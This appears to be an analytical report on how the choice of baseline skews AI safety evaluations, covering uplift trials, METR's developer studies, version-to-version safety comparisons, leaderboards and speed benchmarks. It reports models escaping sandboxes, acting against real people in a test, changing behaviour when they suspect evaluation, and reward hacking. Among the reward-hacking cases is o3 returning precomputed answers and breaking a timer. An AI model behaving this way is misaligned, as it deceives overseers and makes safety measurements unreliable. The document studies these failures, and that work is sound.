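These trials all used models from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since. *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures from a 2026 virology trial in which the comparison group scored 27% and the best AI-assisted group scored 68%. The ratio is 2.5, the same as for Opus 4 a year earlier, but the task was different, so this doesn't show that progress stopped. The count of critical errors is more informative because it doesn't depend on the comparison group. Participants averaged 6.6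 critical errors with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview.

### What the comparison group may use

The main trials kept AI away from their comparison groups with very different degrees of rigour:

| Trial | What the comparison group could use | AI-written search answers | AI use by the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | "Basic internet resources" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
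| Zhang and colleagues | Internet search and other non-AI sources | Participants had to avoid them by using Google's "Web" tab | The study's own platform logged AI use, but participants could have used AI elsewhere |
| Hong and colleagues | Search engines, YouTube, databases, and forums they could read but not post to | Blocked by a firewall | 4 of 76 people admitted occasional use |

The comparison group's access to AI can change the result as much as the model does. The Opus 4 group scored 63%, which is 2.5 times the comparison group's 25%. If the comparison group had scored 40%, the ratio would have been 1.6, even with the same model, users and plans. AI-written search answers or cheating might raise a comparison group's score in this way. If a share *c* of the comparison group secretly uses a model as good as Opus 4, the group's expected score is 25 + 38*c*, which reaches 40 when about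 four in ten people cheat.

A higher-scoring comparison group can also make a threshold impossible to reach. No plan can score above 100%, so if the comparison group scores 40%, the ratio can be at most 2.5, which Anthropic would have considered acceptable. In the trial Anthropic ran, the comparison group scored 25%, so the ratio could not exceed 4 and no model could have reached the upper threshold of 5. Anthropic's alternative limit was a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which presumably means a gain of 80 percentage points, but the largest possible gain was 75.

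Worse, the ratio can fall while the danger grows. If free AI tools raise an ordinary person's score from 25% to 40%, more people can write a dangerous plan. Yet the new model's ratio drops from 2.5 to 1.6, only because the baseline rose.

A virology design task in the Zhang study may show something similar. The comparison group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of the model's advantage, since participants no longer had to search the literature. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

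Cheating is the easier problem. If a share *c* of the comparison group uses the same AI as the other group and benefits equally, the measured difference shrinks to (1 − *c*) times the true one, and knowing *c* is enough to correct for it. In the laboratory trial, the four people who admitted using AI did so in at most a quarter of their sessions, and leaving them out didn't change any conclusion.

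AI that comes with everyone's search engine is harder to deal with, because researchers first have to decide whether it belongs in the baseline. In its 2025 post, Anthropic argued that one should compare AI with "the most easily accessible alternative", which it took to be the internet. By that reasoning, a comparison group in late 2026 should probably have AI-written search answers and a free chatbot, because a real attacker would have them. But the trial would then measure only what the newest model adds to older ones. Anthropic's own figures show how much this matters. Opus 4 users scored 2.5 times as much as people with only the internet, but 1.5 times as much as people with Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released with lighter safeguards. (The trial used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the released one, so the true figure may be lower still.)

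### Developers who won't work without AI

Researchers can keep novices away from AI for a few weeks with a firewall and hourly pay. Doing the same with professionals who use AI all day is harder, as METR found when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programming.

METR's first trial used data from February to June 2025. According to Fortune, it involved 16 experienced software developers who expected AI to make them faster. They supplied 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

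METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. For the ten who had taken part before, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers these figures unreliable estimates of the size of the effect.

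The trouble came from the tasks that had to be done without AI. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work that way, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

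Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three, cutting the total for all ten from 100 hours to 69.5, a saving of about 30%. If the developer withholds the three tasks on which AI helps most, the measured saving is only 5%. Random assignment doesn't correct this error, because it applies only to the tasks that people submit.

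The two trials therefore can't show how much the tools improved in between. The estimate for the original developers went from 19% slower to 18% faster, but only ten of the 16 returned, and they may have submitted different kinds of tasks. Task times were also harder to measure because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

Trials may also err in the opposite direction and exaggerate what AI adds, because people who have grown used to AI may now do worse without it than they did before it existed. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. If this decline is common, a comparison group in 2026 understates what people could do in 2023. None of these trials measured whether people had lost skill in this way.

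For safety claims, underestimating AI's effect is more worrying than overestimating it, because a small effect suggests that a model is safe. AI use in the comparison group and the absence of AI enthusiasts from the sample both lead to underestimates.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to follow the rules. It is also considering giving everyone fixed tasks, which would stop them from holding any back but make the work less like their real jobs. A third option is to have each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. METR expects this to help with task selection, but even fewer people would agree to take part.

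### Thresholds tied to 2023

A developer that can't observe a world without recent AI can define a hypothetical one. Anthropic's current policy does this in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy such a weapon when the team would "otherwise" have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

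The footnote fixes the AI models, but it is less clear what else should stay fixed. The Opus 4 system card measured success against "tools available in 2023", which could cover much more than AI. Anthropic's 2025 post notes that DNA synthesis has become cheaper and that standard laboratory kits have made materials easier to get. If the baseline fixes all tools at 2023, any later fall in the price of DNA counts as part of the model's effect. Fixing only the AI models largely avoids this problem, because cheaper DNA then helps people on both sides of the comparison. The footnote's narrower wording is therefore better for judging a model, although the world it describes, with 2026 laboratories and 2023 chatbots, has never existed.

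Anthropic's trial didn't test a 2023 baseline either, since its comparison group used the internet of 2025. If AI-written material online helped that group, people with only 2023 tools would have scored below 25%, and Opus 4's ratio against the 2023 baseline would have been higher than 2.53. The error could easily have mattered, since a comparison score of 22% instead of 25% would have raised the ratio above 2.8.

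Researchers could try to recreate the conditions of 2023 by giving a comparison group models from that year that are still available. But people have had three more years to learn how to use chatbots, so the group might get more out of these models than people did in 2023.

### How fast would AI research go without AI?

AI's effect on AI research is even harder to isolate, because nobody can run a second copy of the industry without AI. Under Anthropic's policy, its models reach the threshold for automated research if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons probably related to automation.

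"Dramatically" means twice the baseline rate, or two years of baseline progress in one year. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold increase. Two such years bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so doubling the rate means reaching that increase in one year. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

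Progress must be at least twice as fast as the higher of two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI. The other is the fastest rate it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without such contributions.

A revision in July 2026 settled a case in which the two baselines point in different directions. Suppose research is getting harder, so that progress without AI would slow down, but AI makes up the loss:

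| Year | Progress without AI | AI multiplies it by | Actual progress | Twice the past record of 1.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0 | No |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.0 | No |
| 3 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.0 | No |
| 4 | 0.25 | 8 | 2.0 | Yes |

In year 3, progress is four times as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than it was in year 1. Anthropic says it would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and progress may well stay steady if the slowdown from other causes continues to offset AI's help. The revision is also more practical, because Anthropic can measure its past rate of progress but can only guess at the rate without AI.

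The weakness appears in year 4. AI's multiplier doubles, as it did in each of the two years before, but research has stopped getting harder, so actual progress immediately doubles. A developer that watched only the overall rate would have had no warning. The revision also makes the threshold harder to reach, and the company that wrote the revision is also bound by it. Anthropic does acknowledge that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

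Evidence of AI's current effect is thin. When Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low in February 2026, it cited a survey about how its staff used Claude. METR's review found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people judge AI's effect badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

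METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. This evidence is more reliable than the survey because nobody has to guess how fast they would have worked without AI. But it mostly concerns full automation, and an outsider can learn less from it about partial speed-ups.

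Google has one threshold for accelerating AI research and another for automating it because, according to its report on Gemini 3 Pro, either could increase some risks without the other. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with humans still involved.

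The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a rather different impression. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

Both statements could be true if they use different baselines. In year 3 of the example, a developer could truthfully report no acceleration compared with its past and also call AI a major factor in its progress. The situation may also have changed between October and late November. A less charitable explanation is that a company has reasons to downplay self-improvement in a safety report and emphasize it in an interview. As long as neither statement comes with a baseline, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

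### Frozen or current?

A frozen baseline keeps results from different years comparable, but it requires more guesswork each year because fewer people still work the way everyone did in 2023. A current baseline requires less guesswork because researchers can recruit people and give them the tools available today, but it changes as the free alternatives improve.

The current baseline is more useful for deciding whether to release one more model, and the frozen baseline is more useful for judging what AI as a whole has added. A trial could provide both comparisons with three groups: one without AI, one with the free tools everybody has, and one with the new model. Anthropic's 2025 trial came close by including Sonnet 4.

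Because a comparison group without AI gets harder to assemble each year, researchers should record its results now and reuse them. Anthropic already does this with 33 questions about biological weapons, comparing its models' answers with those that novices, people with relevant degrees and specialists with PhDs gave in the summer of 2024. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 questions, while two older Claude models had each beaten them on 18. Anthropic gives this result little weight because human grading makes the scores unreliable. Researchers who reuse stored answers should therefore have the same graders mark the old and new answers together. Otherwise, stricter grading could make a new model look weaker than it is.

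## Does beating an earlier or rival model show that a model is safer?

Comparing a new model with an older one is much easier than running an uplift trial because it needs no volunteers and no comparison group kept away from AI. Developers therefore report many safety results this way, but the results can depend more on the older model than on the new one.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Mythos is the version of its strongest model that approved organisations can use, with fewer safeguards than the public version, Fable. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which models worked in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios.

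| Baseline | Baseline's rate | Mythos 5.2's rate | Difference | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 3.1% | −35.9 points | 92% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 3.1% | −0.2 points | 6% |

Pogorelec's headline includes the phrase "less sandbox-breaking behavior", and Kovacs (2026) has a similar headline, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. Neither names the older model.

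The 6% reduction may be due to chance. If each model had faced 1,000 separate random scenarios, a difference of 0.2 points would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. The test would need about 60,000 scenarios per model to distinguish a gap that small from chance.

The 92% reduction is far too large to be noise, but much of it reflects how badly Mythos 5 behaved. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos 5 had acted against real people during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 35%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found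 Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. A successor could therefore behave much better than Mythos 5 without behaving unusually well.

The incident also changed what a comparison with Mythos 5 means, although the model itself stayed the same. "No worse than Mythos 5" would have sounded reassuring when Anthropic released the model in June, but it no longer did by August, when UK AISI published its account of the incident.

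Users are upgrading from Mythos 5.1, so it is the obvious baseline, but neither comparison in the table uses it. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 describes mixed safety results compared with Mythos 5. It also reports that 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

A lower rate doesn't guarantee less harm either. The expected number of incidents is the rate multiplied by the number of tasks, and people give better models more work. Mythos 5.2 would have to do about 12.6 times as many tasks as Mythos 5 (39 / 3.1) to cause as many incidents, but only about 6% more tasks than Opus 5.5. Comparing harm this way assumes that an incident does the same damage whichever model causes it, which is optimistic when the newer model is more capable.

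### How developers report the comparison

Developers differ in which older models they name and whether they publish the underlying rates. *Section 4a*, a set of online notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), gives one of the fuller comparisons, covering how often models that operate a computer through the screen cheat at their tasks. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of the June card, highlights how often models wrote dishonest summaries of their own coding work.

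OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) compared deception in models' answers across a large set of conversations meant to resemble real ChatGPT use. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Flash stated how much more often the model broke Google's content rules than its predecessor.

| New model | What the test measured | New model's rate | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cheating at computer tasks | 3.8% | Opus 4.6: 31.6%; Sonnet 4.6: 20.6% |
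| Claude Fable 5 | Dishonest summaries of code | 4.6% | Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% |
| GPT-5 | Deceptive answers | 2.1% | o3: 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Breaking content rules in text | Not stated | 4.1% worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Breaking content rules about images | Not stated | 9.6% worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash |

Google is the most candid about a decline, but its figures are the least useful because they omit the underlying rates. A rise of 4.1 points from 1% would be alarming, while the same rise from 40% would be a small change in a model that already had a large problem. The other rows give the rates, so readers can calculate the difference or the ratio themselves.

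Sonnet is Anthropic's cheaper line, so comparing Fable 5 with Sonnet 4.6 mixes progress over time with differences in model size and price. That comparison may be useful to someone choosing between the two products, but it is a poor measure of how much Anthropic's best models improved. An Opus or Mythos model would be a better baseline for that.

One favourable comparison is also weak evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour. Mythos Preview cheated at computer tasks at a rate 88% below that of Opus 4.6, but UK AISI found that it continued sabotage already under way at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6. Whether Mythos Preview was safer therefore depends on the test. *MARIA* requires that a better system be no worse on any chosen measure, so under its rule the two models would be incomparable.

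TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* relays Anthropic's launch claim that the model did as well as or better than Anthropic's recent models on most alignment measures. Both "recent" and "most" are vague. A model could match Opus 5.5 on some measures and beat only Mythos 5 on others, and the claim would still be true.

### Fewer blocks

Sometimes a relative result alone doesn't show whether safety got better or worse. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with blocks related to cybersecurity down about 60% and those related to biology down about 40%. These percentages don't show what share of all requests either model blocked, or how many of the blocked requests were dangerous.

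Suppose Fable 5.1 blocked 1,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, and Fable 5.2 blocks only 450 of them. If the new filter removed only false alarms, it still stops all 100 dangerous requests. If it instead reduced blocks of dangerous and harmless requests by the same proportion, it stops only 45 dangerous requests and lets 55 through. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones, which would fit the first case. Confirming this requires a test on requests known to be dangerous, because total blocks fall by the same amount in both cases.

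Pogorelec also reports that, on a capability test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The article calls this a 10.2% relative increase, but it is also a 44% reduction in missed flaws, from 18.7% to 10.4%. Finding more flaws helps both people who repair software and people who attack it, so the improvement doesn't show that the model is safer or less safe until someone specifies who gets access.

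*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the blogger thezvi, quotes a system-card biology result that pairs a relative measure with an absolute one. Graders estimated that teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. That is a 79% increase, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The low feasibility scores are more reassuring because they don't depend on what Opus 5.5 could do. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model doesn't cross the higher biology threshold, but complains that it isn't clear what number would have crossed it. This complaint seems fair, because if each model is only "a bit above the last one", no particular release looks like the one that should trigger new safeguards.

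### When the test or the judge changes

Developers keep revising their safety tests, often for good reasons, so an old model's published score may come from an outdated version of the test. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) warns that Google had improved its evaluations, so the results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier Gemini cards. It compares the new model with Gemini 2.5 Pro under the improved evaluations. However, readers can't add up the changes reported in successive cards. If one card reports a 4-point decline and the next a 10-point improvement, the two tests may differ too much for the sum to be meaningful.

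An AI model often grades the answers, and replacing this judge can move a score as much as rewriting the questions does. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is *r*, the judge catches a share *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, then

measured rate = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose *r*, the true share of harmful answers, is 5% for both the old model and the new one. The old judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, so it flags 6.4% of all answers. A new judge that catches 70% and wrongly flags 1% would flag about 4.5%. A developer that compared the new model's score with the old model's score from last year's model card could announce a 30% reduction in harmful answers, when the drop came entirely from the change of judge.

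A developer can easily correct this error by having the new judge regrade the old model's answers. If the questions have changed too, the developer has to rerun the old model on the new ones.

The older model in a comparison may be a version that was never released. In June 2026, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that it generally outperformed an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved partway through development. If the finished Mythos Preview was better than the checkpoint, the comparison overstates the progress between the two releases. METR also found that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but METR's observations date from September 23, almost seven weeks before the release. METR states these details plainly, and an evaluator working before a release has to test whatever exists at the time. The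 results still apply to the versions tested, which may differ from the released models, and a headline about "Mythos 5.2" will usually omit that distinction.

### The same model at 100% and 70.3%

An AI model's score also depends on the evaluator's choices about the software around it, including the wording of its instructions, its tools, its way of keeping notes and its time limit. ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments, shows how much these choices can matter. It isn't a safety test, but safety tests for agents depend on similar choices.

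In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the result. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Astra therefore leads Fable by 21 points on their best published scores but trails it by 8.7 points on the standard setup. Fable might also improve with a setup adapted to it, so these scores don't show how the two models would compare if each had an adapted setup.

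Both of Astra's scores are valid, but they measure different things. The standard setup shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the adapted setup is closer to showing what a model can do when someone works to get more out of it. The adapted score matters more for dangerous abilities, because a determined attacker will also put in that work.

On a test of dangerous abilities, a poor setup makes a developer's model look safer. Suppose ARC-AGI-3 measured hacking. A developer could score last year's model on the adapted setup and this year's on the standard one, then report that hacking ability had fallen by 29.7 points, even if the two were the same model. This could happen without bad intent, since engineers may have spent a year learning to get the most out of the old model and only two weeks with the new one.

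The wording of instructions can also affect how often a model misbehaves. Mythos Preview's 3.8% rate of cheating at computer tasks comes from runs with a prompt against cheating. If the older models were tested without one, the prompt accounts for part of the 88% reduction. The result would still have some value, since a company can put the same prompt in its product, but it could put the prompt in the older product too.

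### Models that suspect a test

None of these corrections helps if the new model behaves well because it suspects that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of episodes in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

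Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to showing whether a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than only considering it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how it works. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews a transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%.

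These figures are a problem for comparisons because they differ between models. If suspicion improved every model's behaviour equally, it would largely cancel in the difference, like any shared error. Suppose instead that a share *p* of a model's test runs are affected by suspicion, and that it misbehaves at rate *a* in those runs and *b* in the others. Then

measured rate = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

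and *b* is the better guide to ordinary use. In the extreme case where a suspicious model never misbehaves, *a* is zero and *b* is the measured rate divided by 1 − *p*. Applying Anthropic's shares to the sandbox results gives:

| | Measured rate | Share affected by suspicion | Rate in the other runs, if *a* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% | 5.4% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% | 5.2% |

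The order reverses, and Mythos 5.2 now looks slightly worse than Opus 5.5. This is only an illustration, because the shares come from different tests than the sandbox rates, and no one knows whether *a* is zero. But it does show that modest uncertainty about suspicion is enough to make a 0.2-point lead unreliable. The lead over Mythos 5 is more robust, since 5.4% is still far below 39%. With UK AISI's 96% as the affected share, however, the same formula allows a rate of up to 77.5% in the remaining runs, and even the largest improvement is no longer informative. That figure is surely much too pessimistic, because a passing thought about a test needn't change a model's behavior.

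Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated UK AISI's July incident in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. If a model behaves worse when it thinks nobody real is affected, a test overstates how often it would misbehave among people it believes are real. But they also found that the model frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its belief that people were simulated therefore looks more like an excuse than an explanation. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation.

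That recommendation implies that good and harmful behavior should count differently when a model suspects a test, which seems right. Good behavior is then weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, while harmful behavior shows that suspicion isn't enough to stop it, and in the July incident the people were in fact real.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and UK AISI disagree over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because of awareness of being evaluated. An improvement from training would be an own effect in the ordinary sense. An improvement from evaluation awareness also comes from the model, so it would count towards the own effect in the arithmetic, but it would bring users little benefit.

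Researchers can test the two explanations by making a model less suspicious and seeing whether it behaves differently. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes damping the internal activity associated with suspecting a test, after which some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. cheema criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for offering little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does acknowledge that the model voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

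### Win rates against an ageing model

AlpacaEval, a popular chatbot test from 2023, uses an AI judge to compare a system's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed reference model. GPT-4 beat the first reference, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, about 95% of the time, so a better model could score only slightly higher. The second version changed the reference to a preview of GPT-4 Turbo and also changed the judge, and the same GPT-4 model's win rate fell to about 24%.

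The trouble with an ageing reference is that win rates flatten out as systems pull ahead. Under the rating formula used in chess, a lead of *D* points gives a win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Increasing a lead from 0 to 100 points raises the win rate from 50% to 64%, but increasing it from 400 to 500 raises the win rate only from 91% to 95%. A decline is just as hard to see when the lead is large. If judges compared chatbots for safety against a careless model from 2023, a chatbot whose lead shrank from 800 points to 600 would see its win rate fall only from 99% to 97%. The same 200-point drop would take a chatbot with a 76% win rate down to 50%.

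AI judges also tend to prefer longer answers, so a system can win by writing more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) proposed correcting for this by fitting a model of the judge's choices. The model predicts the chance of winning from three terms: one for the two systems, one for the difference in length, and one for how hard the request is for each system. They then set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted chances over all requests to estimate how often a system would win if both answers were equally long.

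The bias was large. When Dubois and colleagues told the reference model to be concise or verbose, its win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. The correction narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

The correction removed only the bias that it modelled. Later in 2024, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, by Zheng, Pang and colleagues, showed that a "null model", which returns the same text whatever the request, could exploit the judge to reach a corrected win rate of 86.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, even though a model that ignores the request can't be better. Developers are unlikely to submit a null model, but training a model to win a judge's approval could lead it to exploit the same weakness in milder ways, even if nobody intends it.

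### Private variants on a public leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for one. The site turns the votes into ratings without using an AI judge or a fixed reference. The evidence behind a chatbot's rating changes as its opponents change.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few large companies could privately test several variants of a model on the site before a release and then publish only one. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To check whether picking the best variant could raise a rating through luck alone, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies' ratings differed by 17 points.

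The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Companies can train on that data, which makes their models better at the kinds of requests visitors type. The site had also quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to voters, many more than it had officially retired. When old models leave the pool, the remaining models' ratings are based on fewer direct comparisons with them.

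The operators, by then called LMArena, replied that the study contained factual errors and that its simulation of private testing was flawed. They disputed the figures for open models. They also argued that any company could test variants, and that a company that submits fewer hasn't been treated unfairly. They said the site publishes a score only for the model that a company releases, which prevents the company from simply reporting its highest private score.

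The last argument holds only if the model on the leaderboard is the one people can get. In that case, rating the released model on fresh votes removes the effect of lucky votes from the private stage. The developer still gains from having tried 27 variants and released the one people like best, but that is ordinary product development. The condition wasn't met in April 2025, when Meta advertised a high ranking for Llama 4 Maverick that belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later entered the rankings at about 32nd place. LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy didn't match what it expected from companies, and it changed the policy.

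Developers could also test private variants for safety and publish only the best result. Because they run tests throughout training, they could do this at every release, and a reader of the system card would see only one number.

### Evidence of deliberate selection

The Llama 4 case is about the clearest evidence that a large developer presented a flattering comparison, but it concerned popularity with voters rather than safety. There appears to be no public case in which documents, insiders or a regulator showed that a developer picked an older or rival model as a baseline to look safer. No one seems to have studied system cards the way Mullally and Rossi studied mutual funds.

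Developers do publish comparisons that make them look bad, which is some evidence against systematic selection of favorable comparisons. Google reported the declines in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's December findings, notes that Google DeepMind acknowledged Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, and that OpenAI reported a significant drop for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's sandbox results for Mythos 5.2 also include Opus 5.5, which a company that wanted to show only the 92% figure would have left out.

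These disclosures are reassuring about the cases they cover, but they can't show how many unfavourable comparisons went unpublished. A company also risks little by disclosing a result that wouldn't stop a release.

An outside evaluator who tests every model in a series would make selection much harder, but the testing can have gaps. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Mythos 5.1 was the first model for which Anthropic bypassed the institute. This happened about a month after UK AISI published its account of the Mythos 5 incident. The timing invites suspicion but doesn't prove a motive. UK AISI therefore had no pre-release results for Mythos 5.1, the model directly before Mythos 5.2.

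As part of its safety argument, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report also claims that experience with prior models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. That experience is reasonable evidence if Anthropic understood the prior models well. However, the report lists among its limitations that awareness of testing may be more common than Anthropic believes. If that was already true of the prior models, experience with them is weaker evidence.

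## Can an AI agent gain by making its baseline worse?

A developer can rarely change a rival's model, but an AI agent often works close to its baseline. In a test of code speed, the agent receives a working program and has to write a faster one that gives the same answers. The evaluator runs both, sometimes on a computer whose files or settings the agent can change, and computes

score = baseline program's time / agent's program's time

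If both programs take 100 milliseconds, the score is 1. The agent can double the score by cutting its program's time to 50 milliseconds or, without improving the software, by making the baseline take 200.

Capping the score doesn't remove this incentive. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) rewards the share of the baseline's time that the agent saves, so a program that is twice as fast earns 0.5 and no program can earn more than 1. An agent whose program takes 100 milliseconds, the same as the baseline, would also earn 0.5 if it slowed the baseline to 200 milliseconds.

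Like Lazear's workers, an agent that learns from such a score will tend to do whatever raises it most easily. Adding a single pause is enough to slow a program down, whereas doubling the speed of a well-written one may be impossible. Yet although agents often cheat in speed tests, they mostly do so in ways other than sabotaging their baselines.

### Fooling the timer and the check

Much of the evidence comes from KernelBench, a test with 250 tasks in which a model writes GPU kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on a graphics chip. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the ratio above to train a model on these tasks. The baseline's time was correct, but the model learned to move its own work to a part of the chip that the timer didn't measure. This raised the measured overall speedup to 18 times without changing the real speed.

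METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast kernel and cheated on both the answer and the timing. It found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it as its own, and stopped the timer from waiting for the work to finish. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time, so it probably had not misunderstood the task.

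Other agents exploit repeated inputs. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) deliberately loosened its own protections as an experiment. When every run used the same inputs, one program stored its earlier results and scored a 5,309-fold speedup, compared with 20-fold on new inputs. In *InferenceBench* (2026), a test of how fast agents can make a language model run, GPT-5.3 Codex subverted the measurement, so the server it set up reported 118 million tokens (word fragments) per second.

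It isn't always clear what counts as cheating. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) points out that tuning a program to one fixed workload can be good engineering if the user will only run that workload. It suggests checking whether the speedup remains when the evaluator swaps in equivalent inputs.

Three other sources help show how common cheating is. Shetty and Jain (2025) examined models' solutions on GSO, a test of making real software faster. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel test from the chipmaker NVIDIA. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, including a family about speed.

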